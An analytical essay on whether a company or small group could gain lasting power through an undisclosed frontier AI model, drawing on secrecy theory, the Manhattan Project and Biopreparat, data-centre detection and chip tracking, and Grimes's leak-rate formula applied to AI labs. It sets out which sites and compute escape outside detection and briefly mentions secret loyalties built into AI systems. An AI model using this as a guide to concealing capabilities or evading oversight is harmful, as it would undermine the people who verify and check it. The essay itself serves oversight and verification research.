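# Undetected Concentration of Power Through a Hidden Capability

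## What a hidden capability is and what it would take to dominate with one

Undetected concentration of power is the possibility that a state, an agency, a company or a few people inside one could gain lasting dominance over others through a capability those others do not know it has. Wartime codebreaking and the atomic bomb are the familiar precedents. In late 2026, discussion of this possibility tends to focus on artificial intelligence. An AI company might have a model far stronger than anything its customers, competitors or government have seen, known to its whole staff or only to the chief executive and a dozen researchers. The question is whether those people could use the model to make themselves impossible to stop before outsiders understood what was happening.

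The premise that a company could have a hidden capability has some support. Madison Mills's 2026 Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary of it in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, both companies have unreleased models that significantly exceed anything the public can use. Having a stronger model is still far from dominance, and most of the argument is about whether and how one could lead to the other.

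### Some vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its generation. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until the program does its tasks well. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the developer rewards it for producing desired results. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and the term also covers the chips and data centres that supply it. A finished model is a set of files, so its owner can run as many copies at once as the available compute allows. A handful of people with a strong enough model might therefore get the work of a large organisation done without hiring its staff.

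A developer can use a model long before customers can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower definition, limited to models that do privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. Here we use the broader definition and extend it to models that customers can also use, when the developer uses them for its own work. The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best model and the best one the public can use, in months or in measured ability.

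The gap matters because outsiders learn about released models mostly by using them. Thousands of customers find faults, journalists write about them, and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and governments generally see little of it. Developers may never release some of what they build. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the Axios report, lists keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories among the options staff were debating, though neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation.

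### Capability, decisive, hidden

A capability is something an actor can do reliably enough to plan around. Being able to break into most banks with a powerful model would be a capability, but owning the model would not be enough. An older example is the zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence service that knows of one can break into machines whose owners believe they are secure.

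The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination. Very few secrets come anywhere near this, so proving that a company is hiding something does not show that it could rule a country.

A capability is hidden when those who might resist or restrain its holder do not know that the holder has it. If they know about it, rivals can build defences or race to catch up, and legislators can cut off money, summon witnesses and change the law. The public can vote, protest or stop buying from the holder, and the holder's own staff can refuse to cooperate. These groups seldom know the same things at the same time.

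The Manhattan Project is the standard example. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says the project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet intelligence found out anyway. The essay predicts that the Chinese government will probably know about a secret project to build AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, whether or not the American public does. It also argues that the project's leaders would have reason to tell the president. If an employee later blew the whistle, a president who already knew would see the employee as a traitor, whereas one who hadn't known might shut the project down. This AGI scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a secret could leak to a foreign adversary and still be kept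 from people with legal authority to intervene.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for a whole company, for selected teams, and for a few individuals. In their most restrictive case, only the chief executive has access, so even a board member is effectively an outsider. People who work with a model every day may also not know everything about it. A secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group, would be hidden from most of the staff who built the system as well as from its users.

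### Four things that can be secret

The holders of a capability can hide that it exists, how it works, that they are using it, or that they caused its effects. Any of these can become known while the others stay secret. After August 1945, everyone knew that the atomic bomb existed and who had used it, but how to build one remained classified. People assume that their government has undercover agents and know broadly what they do, but not where the agents are being used. A navy can see that its ships are being sunk but blame spies or bad luck, not realizing that the enemy has broken its cipher.

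An operation can be designed to hide who was behind it, even though the victim knows that something has happened. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) cites the doctrine of plausible deniability, under which the United States ran covert operations so that it could deny its part in them if they were discovered.

For AI, the case to watch is probably a publicly known model whose most important use is secret. A company could announce the model, publish its test scores, and sell access to it without disclosing what the company's leadership does with an unrestricted copy.

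### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's article is mainly about a different distinction, between shallow and deep secrets, which he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that something is being withheld, and deep if they do not suspect that there is anything to know. An employee who has heard that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret, and she can ask about it, worry about it or look for another job. If she has no idea there was a meeting, the secret is deep and she can do none of these things, however vigilant she is.

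Pozen's contribution was to treat a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. As more people hear of the plot, there are more potential leakers and more conversations among insiders from which outsiders can piece things together. It also matters who those people are, because a few Justice Department lawyers, trained to ask whether a thing is legal, may change the outcome more than another fifty intelligence officers would. Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public learned of it the day after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

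He wrote about governments, but the measures apply fairly well to companies too. If a company's safety staff, outside testers and board all know what its best model can do, the secret is much shallower than if only forty engineers on a single team know, even if the company has told the public nothing in either case.

How deep a secret is, however, depends on how one describes it. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. In 1943 anyone could have guessed that the American government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone outside the field could have anticipated that it was developing a nuclear one. For Pozen, whether the bomb was a deep or a shallow secret depends on which of those two facts one takes the secret to be. The same problem affects nearly every claim about AI companies. It is now common knowledge that developers hold better models than the ones they sell. But a particular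 company's ability to do a specific thing with such a model may still be a deep secret, and general awareness of the gap gives little warning of it.

Deep and shallow secrets differ in what an outsider can do next. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010), written for users of the American Freedom of Information Act, points out that people can hardly request a document they do not know exists. A shallow secret at least gives them something to ask for. When Google presented its Gemini 4 Argon model, it at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity workers, and Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) could immediately complain that the published results were Google's own and that hardly anyone could check them. The Axios report had a similar effect in Congress, where Representative Greg Casar of Texas, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic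 and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

Shallow secrets can still be harmful. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. People can know for years that an agency is withholding something and still be quite wrong about how bad the secret is.

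### Five conditions

For a hidden capability to carry its holder all the way to dominance without detection, five things have to be true together.

1. The holder builds the capability without outsiders noticing. Building leaves signatures, meaning traces that outsiders could pick up, such as power draw, purchases and staff movements.
2. The people who know keep quiet. The relevant quantity is the leak rate, the chance per person per year that someone who knows a secret exposes it, on purpose or by accident. The danger to the holder grows with the number of people and with the years.
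3. Nobody else acquires the same capability. Others may steal it, or reach it by independent discovery, which needs neither theft nor disclosure. As long as neither happens the holder has exclusive access: only a few people can use a capability far beyond what others have.
4. The holder uses the capability without revealing it. Effects on victims are signatures too, and a capability that its holder never uses brings very little power.
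5. The holder turns it into power before anyone can respond. What counts here is the detection lag, the time between an act and its discovery by someone able to do something about it.

A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step sounds likely. If, for illustration, each of the five conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent.

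The steps also affect one another, so they need to be estimated together. Involving fewer people makes a secret easier to keep but usually makes a large project harder to carry out. If AI systems do most of the work, that trade-off weakens, and it becomes easier both to build the capability unseen and to keep it secret.

The failure of one of the five conditions would not necessarily stop the holder, however. A leak, a suspicious electricity bill or a victim who works out what happened exposes the capability, but the holder still has it. The United States revealed the atomic bomb by using it, and remained the only country to possess one for another four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. When a rival matches the capability, the holder's lead shrinks even if the secret holds. So for each way in which a secret might fail, one has to ask whether the holder would lose the lead or only the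 secrecy. If only the secrecy, one also has to ask whether anyone would still have the means and the time to act, since a holder may need secrecy only until no one does.

### Who thinks it could happen

Stix and colleagues argue that AI systems which improve AI software could make a company far more powerful without the hardware purchases that outsiders normally watch for. They acknowledge that very little public evidence exists about what companies do internally, so the scenario is supported by argument but no observed case. AI Futures Project also expects secrecy, with only a few teams, plus leadership and security staff, knowing what the latest systems can do. It guesses that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement.

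Doubters point out that large secret projects have usually required many people, a lot of equipment and the absence of capable competitors. Pozen's reasoning about numbers supports them, because every additional insider is another possible leak. The Axios report also supports them up to a point, since more than two dozen people were willing to talk to a reporter about models their employers had not released. But those models already existed, and the report is weak evidence about whether a group of ten would have talked, or how soon.

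Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people, and how much contact with the outside world, the work will need once AI does a large part of it. AI Futures Project allows that it could be wrong about this. If training had to draw on millions of live customer interactions, for instance, concealment would be inherently difficult. The project does not expect that to be necessary if AGI arrives in the next few years.

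## Whether the capability can be built without outsiders noticing

Besides its power draw, purchases and staff movements, a large secret project leaves other signatures. Its machines give off a lot of heat, and researchers who join it usually stop publishing. But a signature helps outsiders only if they notice it and work out what it means. Two weapons programmes of the last century left plenty of signatures, and outsiders had very mixed success in interpreting them.

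### The Manhattan Project

The United States Army set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, most of it for huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and ran background checks on all of them. Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where physicists designed the bomb, did not appear on maps.

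The Manhattan Project's construction sites were too large to hide from the people who lived nearby, so the Army hid their purpose. Most workers did not know what they were making. Unusual purchases revealed little as long as hardly anyone saw the whole list. For example, copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make coils for its electromagnets.

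Congress paid for all this mostly without knowing it, because the War Department folded the money into its general budget. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wartime waste, began asking about Hanford. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few Senate leaders that June, when they needed more money. Most other members learned of the bomb after Hiroshima. Truman got a full account in April 1945, after he became president.

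Soviet intelligence did much better. It received reports on British bomb research starting in 1941 and later had several sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both of whom had passed security vetting.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly inferred from scientific journals, without any help from spies, that the United States had an atomic bomb project. He had helped to discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split by themselves, and had published the result in 1940. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British nuclear physicists had almost disappeared from the journals. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Flerov wrote to Stalin that April, arguing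 that the lack of papers meant the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flerov's inference did not reveal the design or how far the Americans had got, and historians usually give the spies at least as much credit for the Soviet decision to start a programme. But for Flerov, the inference turned a deep secret into a shallow one. The method worked because physicists had been publishing freely and then stopped. It would work less well on AI companies today, because they have kept most of the details of their best models to themselves for years, and one more unpublished method would hardly stand out.

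### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines, drugs and other biotechnology, and was using it to develop biological weapons. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people at dozens of sites. There are no reliable accounts of what it cost, but former insiders' estimates for the whole Soviet programme run up to about a billion dollars a year.

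In April 1979 a laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory belonged to the Defence Ministry, not Biopreparat, but it was part of the same weapons effort. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the American government said publicly that it suspected a weapons accident, but it could not prove this, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city. In 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

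By then the programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it as much larger than Western governments had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the same year Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's part in the Sverdlovsk deaths.

Outsiders detected the programme around fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded and ten years after an accident that killed dozens of people. They could see the buildings, and a few analysts suspected what they were for. But a plant that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and it took an insider to settle the question. A data centre poses a similar problem, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that nobody outside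 has heard of.

### What a data centre gives away

The largest AI sites are very hard to miss. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as a $32 billion project that covers more land than 450 soccer fields and needs about as much electricity as Seattle. Around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Epoch AI calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because something this big is substantially harder to keep secret from the rest of the world.

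Analysts measure such sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would give the same performance. Estimates of the power needed for 100,000 H100s range from about 100 to 150 megawatts (MW). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network included. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model, Grok 4, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and expected the largest training runs two years later to need around 2.5 million.

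Epoch AI also runs the best-known public search for these sites. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually starts with a news story, company announcement or social media post. Researchers then check satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They also read local permits, since diesel generators normally need one for air quality. They can estimate how much power the computers use by counting and measuring the fans on the cooling units. Where they had another figure to compare, their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. The team has also found sites by chance, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres it had not known about while looking for part of a Meta site in Ohio.

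In November 2025 the database covered about 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By late 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably uncounted rather than hidden, because the team looks for the biggest sites first and began with the United States. But the team acknowledges a blind spot for data centres below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious external cooling fans but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

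Satellite images work best when an analyst already knows where to look. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's site in Memphis, photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after a public outcry. The same study found satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or to following what they do once they are running. After construction, an analyst may see little more than cars in the car park.

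*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape detection by outsiders. It is meant for governments that might one day want to enforce a treaty on AI. The table gives the paper's figures for sites whose owners don't try to hide them.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
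| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers of a kind that hospitals and hotels also have | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but deliberate concealment would make sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

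Electricity records can separately help identify a data centre, because it draws roughly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An investigator needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government will not usually get. Other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have equally flat loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW.

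Outsiders can learn more from chip records, because so few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the rest could be traced with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would draw around a gigawatt, so they are very unlikely to be together in one secret building. It is much less certain that outsiders would notice them if they were spread over many smaller sites.

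*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. This is partly because developers are getting better at training a model across several sites, so an inspector who finds only large buildings could miss a large project. But a purchase record identifies the chips' owner, who may not be the one using them.

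In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work the methods closest to being ready, with satellite images as a supplement. Of the methods listed here, only human sources could reveal what a model can do. Their usefulness depends on how many people know about the capability and how loyal those people are, so a very small group is the difficult case here too.

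Recruitment can itself reveal a project, because well-known researchers who join it leave behind colleagues who will wonder where they went. This would be hard to avoid for a secret project at a remote site, like a modern Los Alamos. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go and work for a startup instead. An existing AI company has less of a problem because it already employs the people it needs, and everyone expects them to be there.

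A company could build a hidden capability in a data centre that everybody knows about. Most research on detection assumes a government that is secretly breaking a promise, which is why it focuses so much on finding hidden sites. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity under deals that are often secret. Power readings might help to distinguish training from serving customers, but Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if someone were trying to mislead the observer. Even if the readings revealed a training run, they would not show what the finished model could do.

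### Growth from software alone

So far, the signatures have been roughly proportional to the size of the effort. That would change if AI systems could improve AI software without new hardware, as Stix and colleagues expect. They think a company in that position might give outsiders no visible warning.

Their illustration starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a company can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the compute. They then suppose that an AI system raises the rate to nine times a year. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company would make a normal year's progress every six months.

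The paper describes going from 3x to 9x a year as tripling the rate of progress, which is a little misleading because it makes the increase sound larger than it is. Since 9 is 3 squared, the speed only doubles. Research that went three times as fast would give 27x a year and would fit a year's progress at the original rate into four months.

Even so, anyone who judged companies by their hardware would soon underestimate one with accelerated algorithmic progress. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 chips and start with equally good algorithms. After two years, the ordinary company's algorithms are 9 times as efficient as at the start, and the accelerated company's are 81 times as efficient. Satellite images of the two would look the same, but the accelerated company would get nine times as much out of every chip.

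Research needs experiments, and experiments need compute, which may limit how much AI researchers can speed it up. Testing a better training method means training a model, and some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. A thousand new AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for them. Suppose that experiments take up half the time in a typical project, and that AI does everything else instantly. The project then takes half as long, which matches the doubling in the example. There would be no further gain until experiments became faster or needed less compute.

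Whether research labour can substitute for compute is an open question, and the evidence is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied this using data from four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace compute quite easily. When they allowed for frontier experiments growing along with the AI models, extra labour was of little use without extra compute. Both results come from the same small body of data. Epoch AI (2025) has pointed out the need for experiments to inform the debate, which has relied heavily on modelling of this kind.

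Reports that AI writes much of a company's code also don't show how much AI is speeding up its research. Stix and colleagues cited Google's statement that AI had generated more than a quarter of its new code, and AI systems have become far better programmers since the paper appeared in April 2025. But programming is only one part of research, and if compute for experiments is the bottleneck, much faster programming might speed up discovery only slightly.

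The compute objection is a good argument against unlimited growth, but a weaker reason to expect that outsiders would notice. A leading company already has a very large stock of chips and is buying more for ordinary commercial reasons. It could move some of them from serving customers to running experiments without building anything. Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but those have many innocent explanations. The research's need for more compute would become visible only if it exceeded what the company could plausibly be using for its normal business.

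Stix and colleagues therefore seem right that hardware might give little warning, but they do not establish the stronger claim that there would be "no visible sign." The company would still have staff around the work, at least at first, and competitors would notice if its products suddenly improved. To keep them from noticing, the company would have to hold back its best models, perhaps at considerable cost. The argument also depends on AI being able to do most of the research, which Stix and colleagues say was not yet feasible when they wrote the paper.

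### Whether rival states could watch each other

One proposal for keeping the peace between the United States and China depends on whether outsiders would notice such a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would have much reason to try. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, where each side can be confident that it would see a missile launch. Teague and colleagues point out that, for AI, each side would need to know where the other's compute is. Each would also need to know roughly what the other is doing with it.

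The first part looks achievable for big sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. If a nonprofit can do that, the American government can presumably do much more. The threat of attack is also credible. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

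Knowing what a site is for is much harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using its compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the general case against the proposal in a 2025 article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state might overlook a real breakthrough and fail to act in time, or mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance and attack for no reason.

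Supporters can reply that deterrence has never needed perfect knowledge, and that spies can find out what satellites cannot. This has some merit, since the largest espionage organisations have more than a thousand staff, and AI Frontiers says that keeping them out would take a level of security never before seen in AI research. But espionage has a mixed record. Soviet spies got deep inside the Manhattan Project, while Western intelligence had no comparable source inside Biopreparat for well over a decade. A state planning its defences could not know in advance whether its spies would succeed.

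Faster progress makes the problem worse, because spies and analysts need time to report and leaders need time to decide whether to believe them. If the pace of progress doubled, as in the example from Stix and colleagues, a six-month-old report would be as out of date as a year-old one is now. Deterrence of this kind probably works best against a long build-up with a lot of new construction, and worst against a sudden advance inside a data centre that outsiders have known about for years.

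## Whether the people who know will keep the secret

When a project grows inside a data centre that everyone already knows about, outsiders' only good source may be the people who work on it. One of them might talk to a journalist, defect, or send a document to the wrong address.

The physicist David Robert Grimes devised a formula for the chance that someone leaks a secret, given the leak rate, the number of people who know and the number of years they have to keep quiet. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have stayed silent. The formula doesn't assume that the plot is imaginary, so it can also give a first estimate for a real secret.

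### The formula and the numbers that go into it

Suppose that everyone who knows the secret has the same leak rate, p. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through a year without exposing it. If N people know, and each behaves independently of the others, the chance that all of them get through the year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does not is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate of exposure, much as a physicist would treat radioactive decay. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is then

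L = 1 − exp(−φt)

When pN is small, φ is almost exactly pN, and the chance of exposure is about 1 − exp(−pNt). This chance depends only on the product of p, N and t, so a hundred people keeping a secret for one year run the same risk as ten people keeping it for ten years. N counts only people who know enough to give the secret away, which would exclude most of the Manhattan Project's workers.

To estimate p, Grimes looked for exposed scandals with usable figures for N and t, and found three. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out, and solved for p.

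| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | Leak rate (p), per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately overestimated N, the number of people who knew each secret. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the programme, and for Tuskegee he used the Public Health Service's entire present-day officer corps. Overcounting lowers the estimated chance that any one person reveals the secret, which makes conspiracies look easier to hide. For his main results he used the lowest of the three rates, about four in a million per person per year.

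At that rate, a secret kept by 50 people has a 0.2 percent chance of being exposed within ten years and a 2 percent chance within a century. With 30,000 people, the chance is 11 percent in the first year and 69 percent within ten. Grimes also calculated how many people can share a secret if the risk of exposure is to be no more than 5 percent. The limit is about 2,500 people for a secret that has to last five years and about 125 for one that has to last a century.

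The formula limits how quickly a very large group can be exposed, because Grimes uses φ as a rate even though it is a probability and cannot exceed 1. However many people know, the chance of exposure in the first year never exceeds 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes at least about three years. Grimes calculated that a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would have a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.68 years. With pN as the rate, it would take less than two years. For groups of a few hundred at his best-case rate, the difference is negligible.

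### Objections to the formula

Three days after the paper appeared, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that the equations failed whenever the number of people keeping the secret changed over time. Grimes had also modelled one-off secrets, whose keepers gradually die and need no replacements. In one of his examples, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. He had applied the leak rate of the people still alive at the end to the whole period, even though more people had known the secret earlier.

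Grimes accepted the point, and his *Correction* (2016), published that March, adds up the changing rate over time. The limit for a one-off secret rose from about 650 people to 1,328, but the new figure covers only the first ten years, while the old one had no time limit. If the secret has to last until every participant has died, the corrected equation and Grimes's mortality figures give a limit of only about 370. The figure of 650 in the press release, University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), is therefore superseded. The results for groups of constant size, including the limit of 125, did not change.

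The shortage of data is a bigger problem. In the same discussion, the science writer Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one of the rates was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* accepts that more people and more time make exposure more likely, but not that Grimes had found the formula for it. There has been little progress since. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same rate without adding any cases.

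This matters little for a hoax with 411,000 participants, which would be exposed at any plausible leak rate, but it matters more for smaller groups. At the FBI rate, a secret that has to last a century can have two keepers instead of 125, and one that has to last five years can have about 42 instead of 2,500. Even the FBI rate could be much too low. Grimes used the laboratory's modern staff of 500 because the complaints covered many kinds of testing, but only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 would give a leak rate of about 4.4 in a thousand, more than a thousand times his best case.

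All three secrets also came out, which biases the estimate in the other direction. If nine similar programmes had stayed secret for every one exposed, the true leak rate would be roughly a tenth of what the exposed cases suggest. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it, and he mentions Watergate as a small conspiracy that came out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed secret, so it can't correct the bias.

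Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, suggests that leak rates can be lower than Grimes's lowest estimate of four in a million. It stayed secret for fifteen years with 30,000 to 40,000 employees, which by his method gives a leak rate of 1.2 to 1.6 in a million. The comparison is rough, because the organisation took years to reach that size and many employees may not have known its purpose. Its employees also lived in a police state that made it very hard to leave or to reach a foreign journalist.

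The assumption of independence also fails in practice, because people who work together share loyalties, fears and sometimes a financial interest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion more than their exercise prices at the end of June 2026. That would be an average of more than $18 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although the filing does not show how the options are distributed, and former employees may hold some of them. A scandal that hurt the share price would cost all the option holders money at once.

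These shared motives generally help a secret survive. The 30,000 people above had a 69 percent chance of exposure within ten years. If nobody would ever talk in half of all such organisations, and people in the other half leaked at twice the usual rate, the average leak rate would be the same, but the chance of exposure would fall to about 45 percent. Exposure could also become more likely if one person's decision to speak encouraged colleagues to do the same.

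### The same calculation for an AI company

The NSA can have leakers prosecuted, and its staff expect to keep secrets for life. AI researchers move between competing companies and have friends at most of them, so their leak rate is probably higher than the NSA's. A rough modern rate can be calculated by dividing the more than two dozen sources in Mills's Axios report of November 2026 by the number of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

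Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed, but confidentially, so we assume here that OpenAI is about as large as Anthropic. On that assumption, 25 sources among 10,600 people come to 2.4 in a thousand. Dividing by Anthropic's staff alone would give 4.7 in a thousand, which is surely too high because the sources came from both companies. If we count these conversations as one year's worth, the lower figure is nearly 600 times Grimes's best case and about ten times his FBI rate.

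This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, which makes the rate too high. But fewer than 10,600 people could have talked, because many employees probably know little about the unreleased models and Anthropic's headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year. Other employees may also have spoken to other reporters. Correcting for either of these would raise the rate.

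The sources also revealed only a shallow secret, because both companies had already shown off results from unreleased models. Telling a reporter anonymously that colleagues are worried about such models is a much smaller step than revealing a deep secret.

The comparison with Grimes is also not quite fair, because his leak rate measures exposures and this one counts people who talked. Edward Snowden's disclosure of PRISM counts as one exposure, so the Axios report should too. If it exposed a secret that 10,600 people had kept for a year, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of roughly one in 10,000. That is still about 25 times his best case, but a little less than half his FBI rate.

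The table shows the chance of exposure within one year, from 1 − exp(−pNt).

| People who know | Grimes's best case (4 in a million) | His FBI case (245 in a million) | Axios sources (2.4 in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 71% | over 99% |

The best-case rate looks far too low for a secret shared by thousands of employees. It implies only a 2 percent chance that a secret known to 5,000 people would be exposed within a year, at a time when a single reporter could find two dozen people willing to talk. The claim that a whole AI company has kept a dramatic capability secret for several years is hard to believe without a good explanation of why nobody leaked it.

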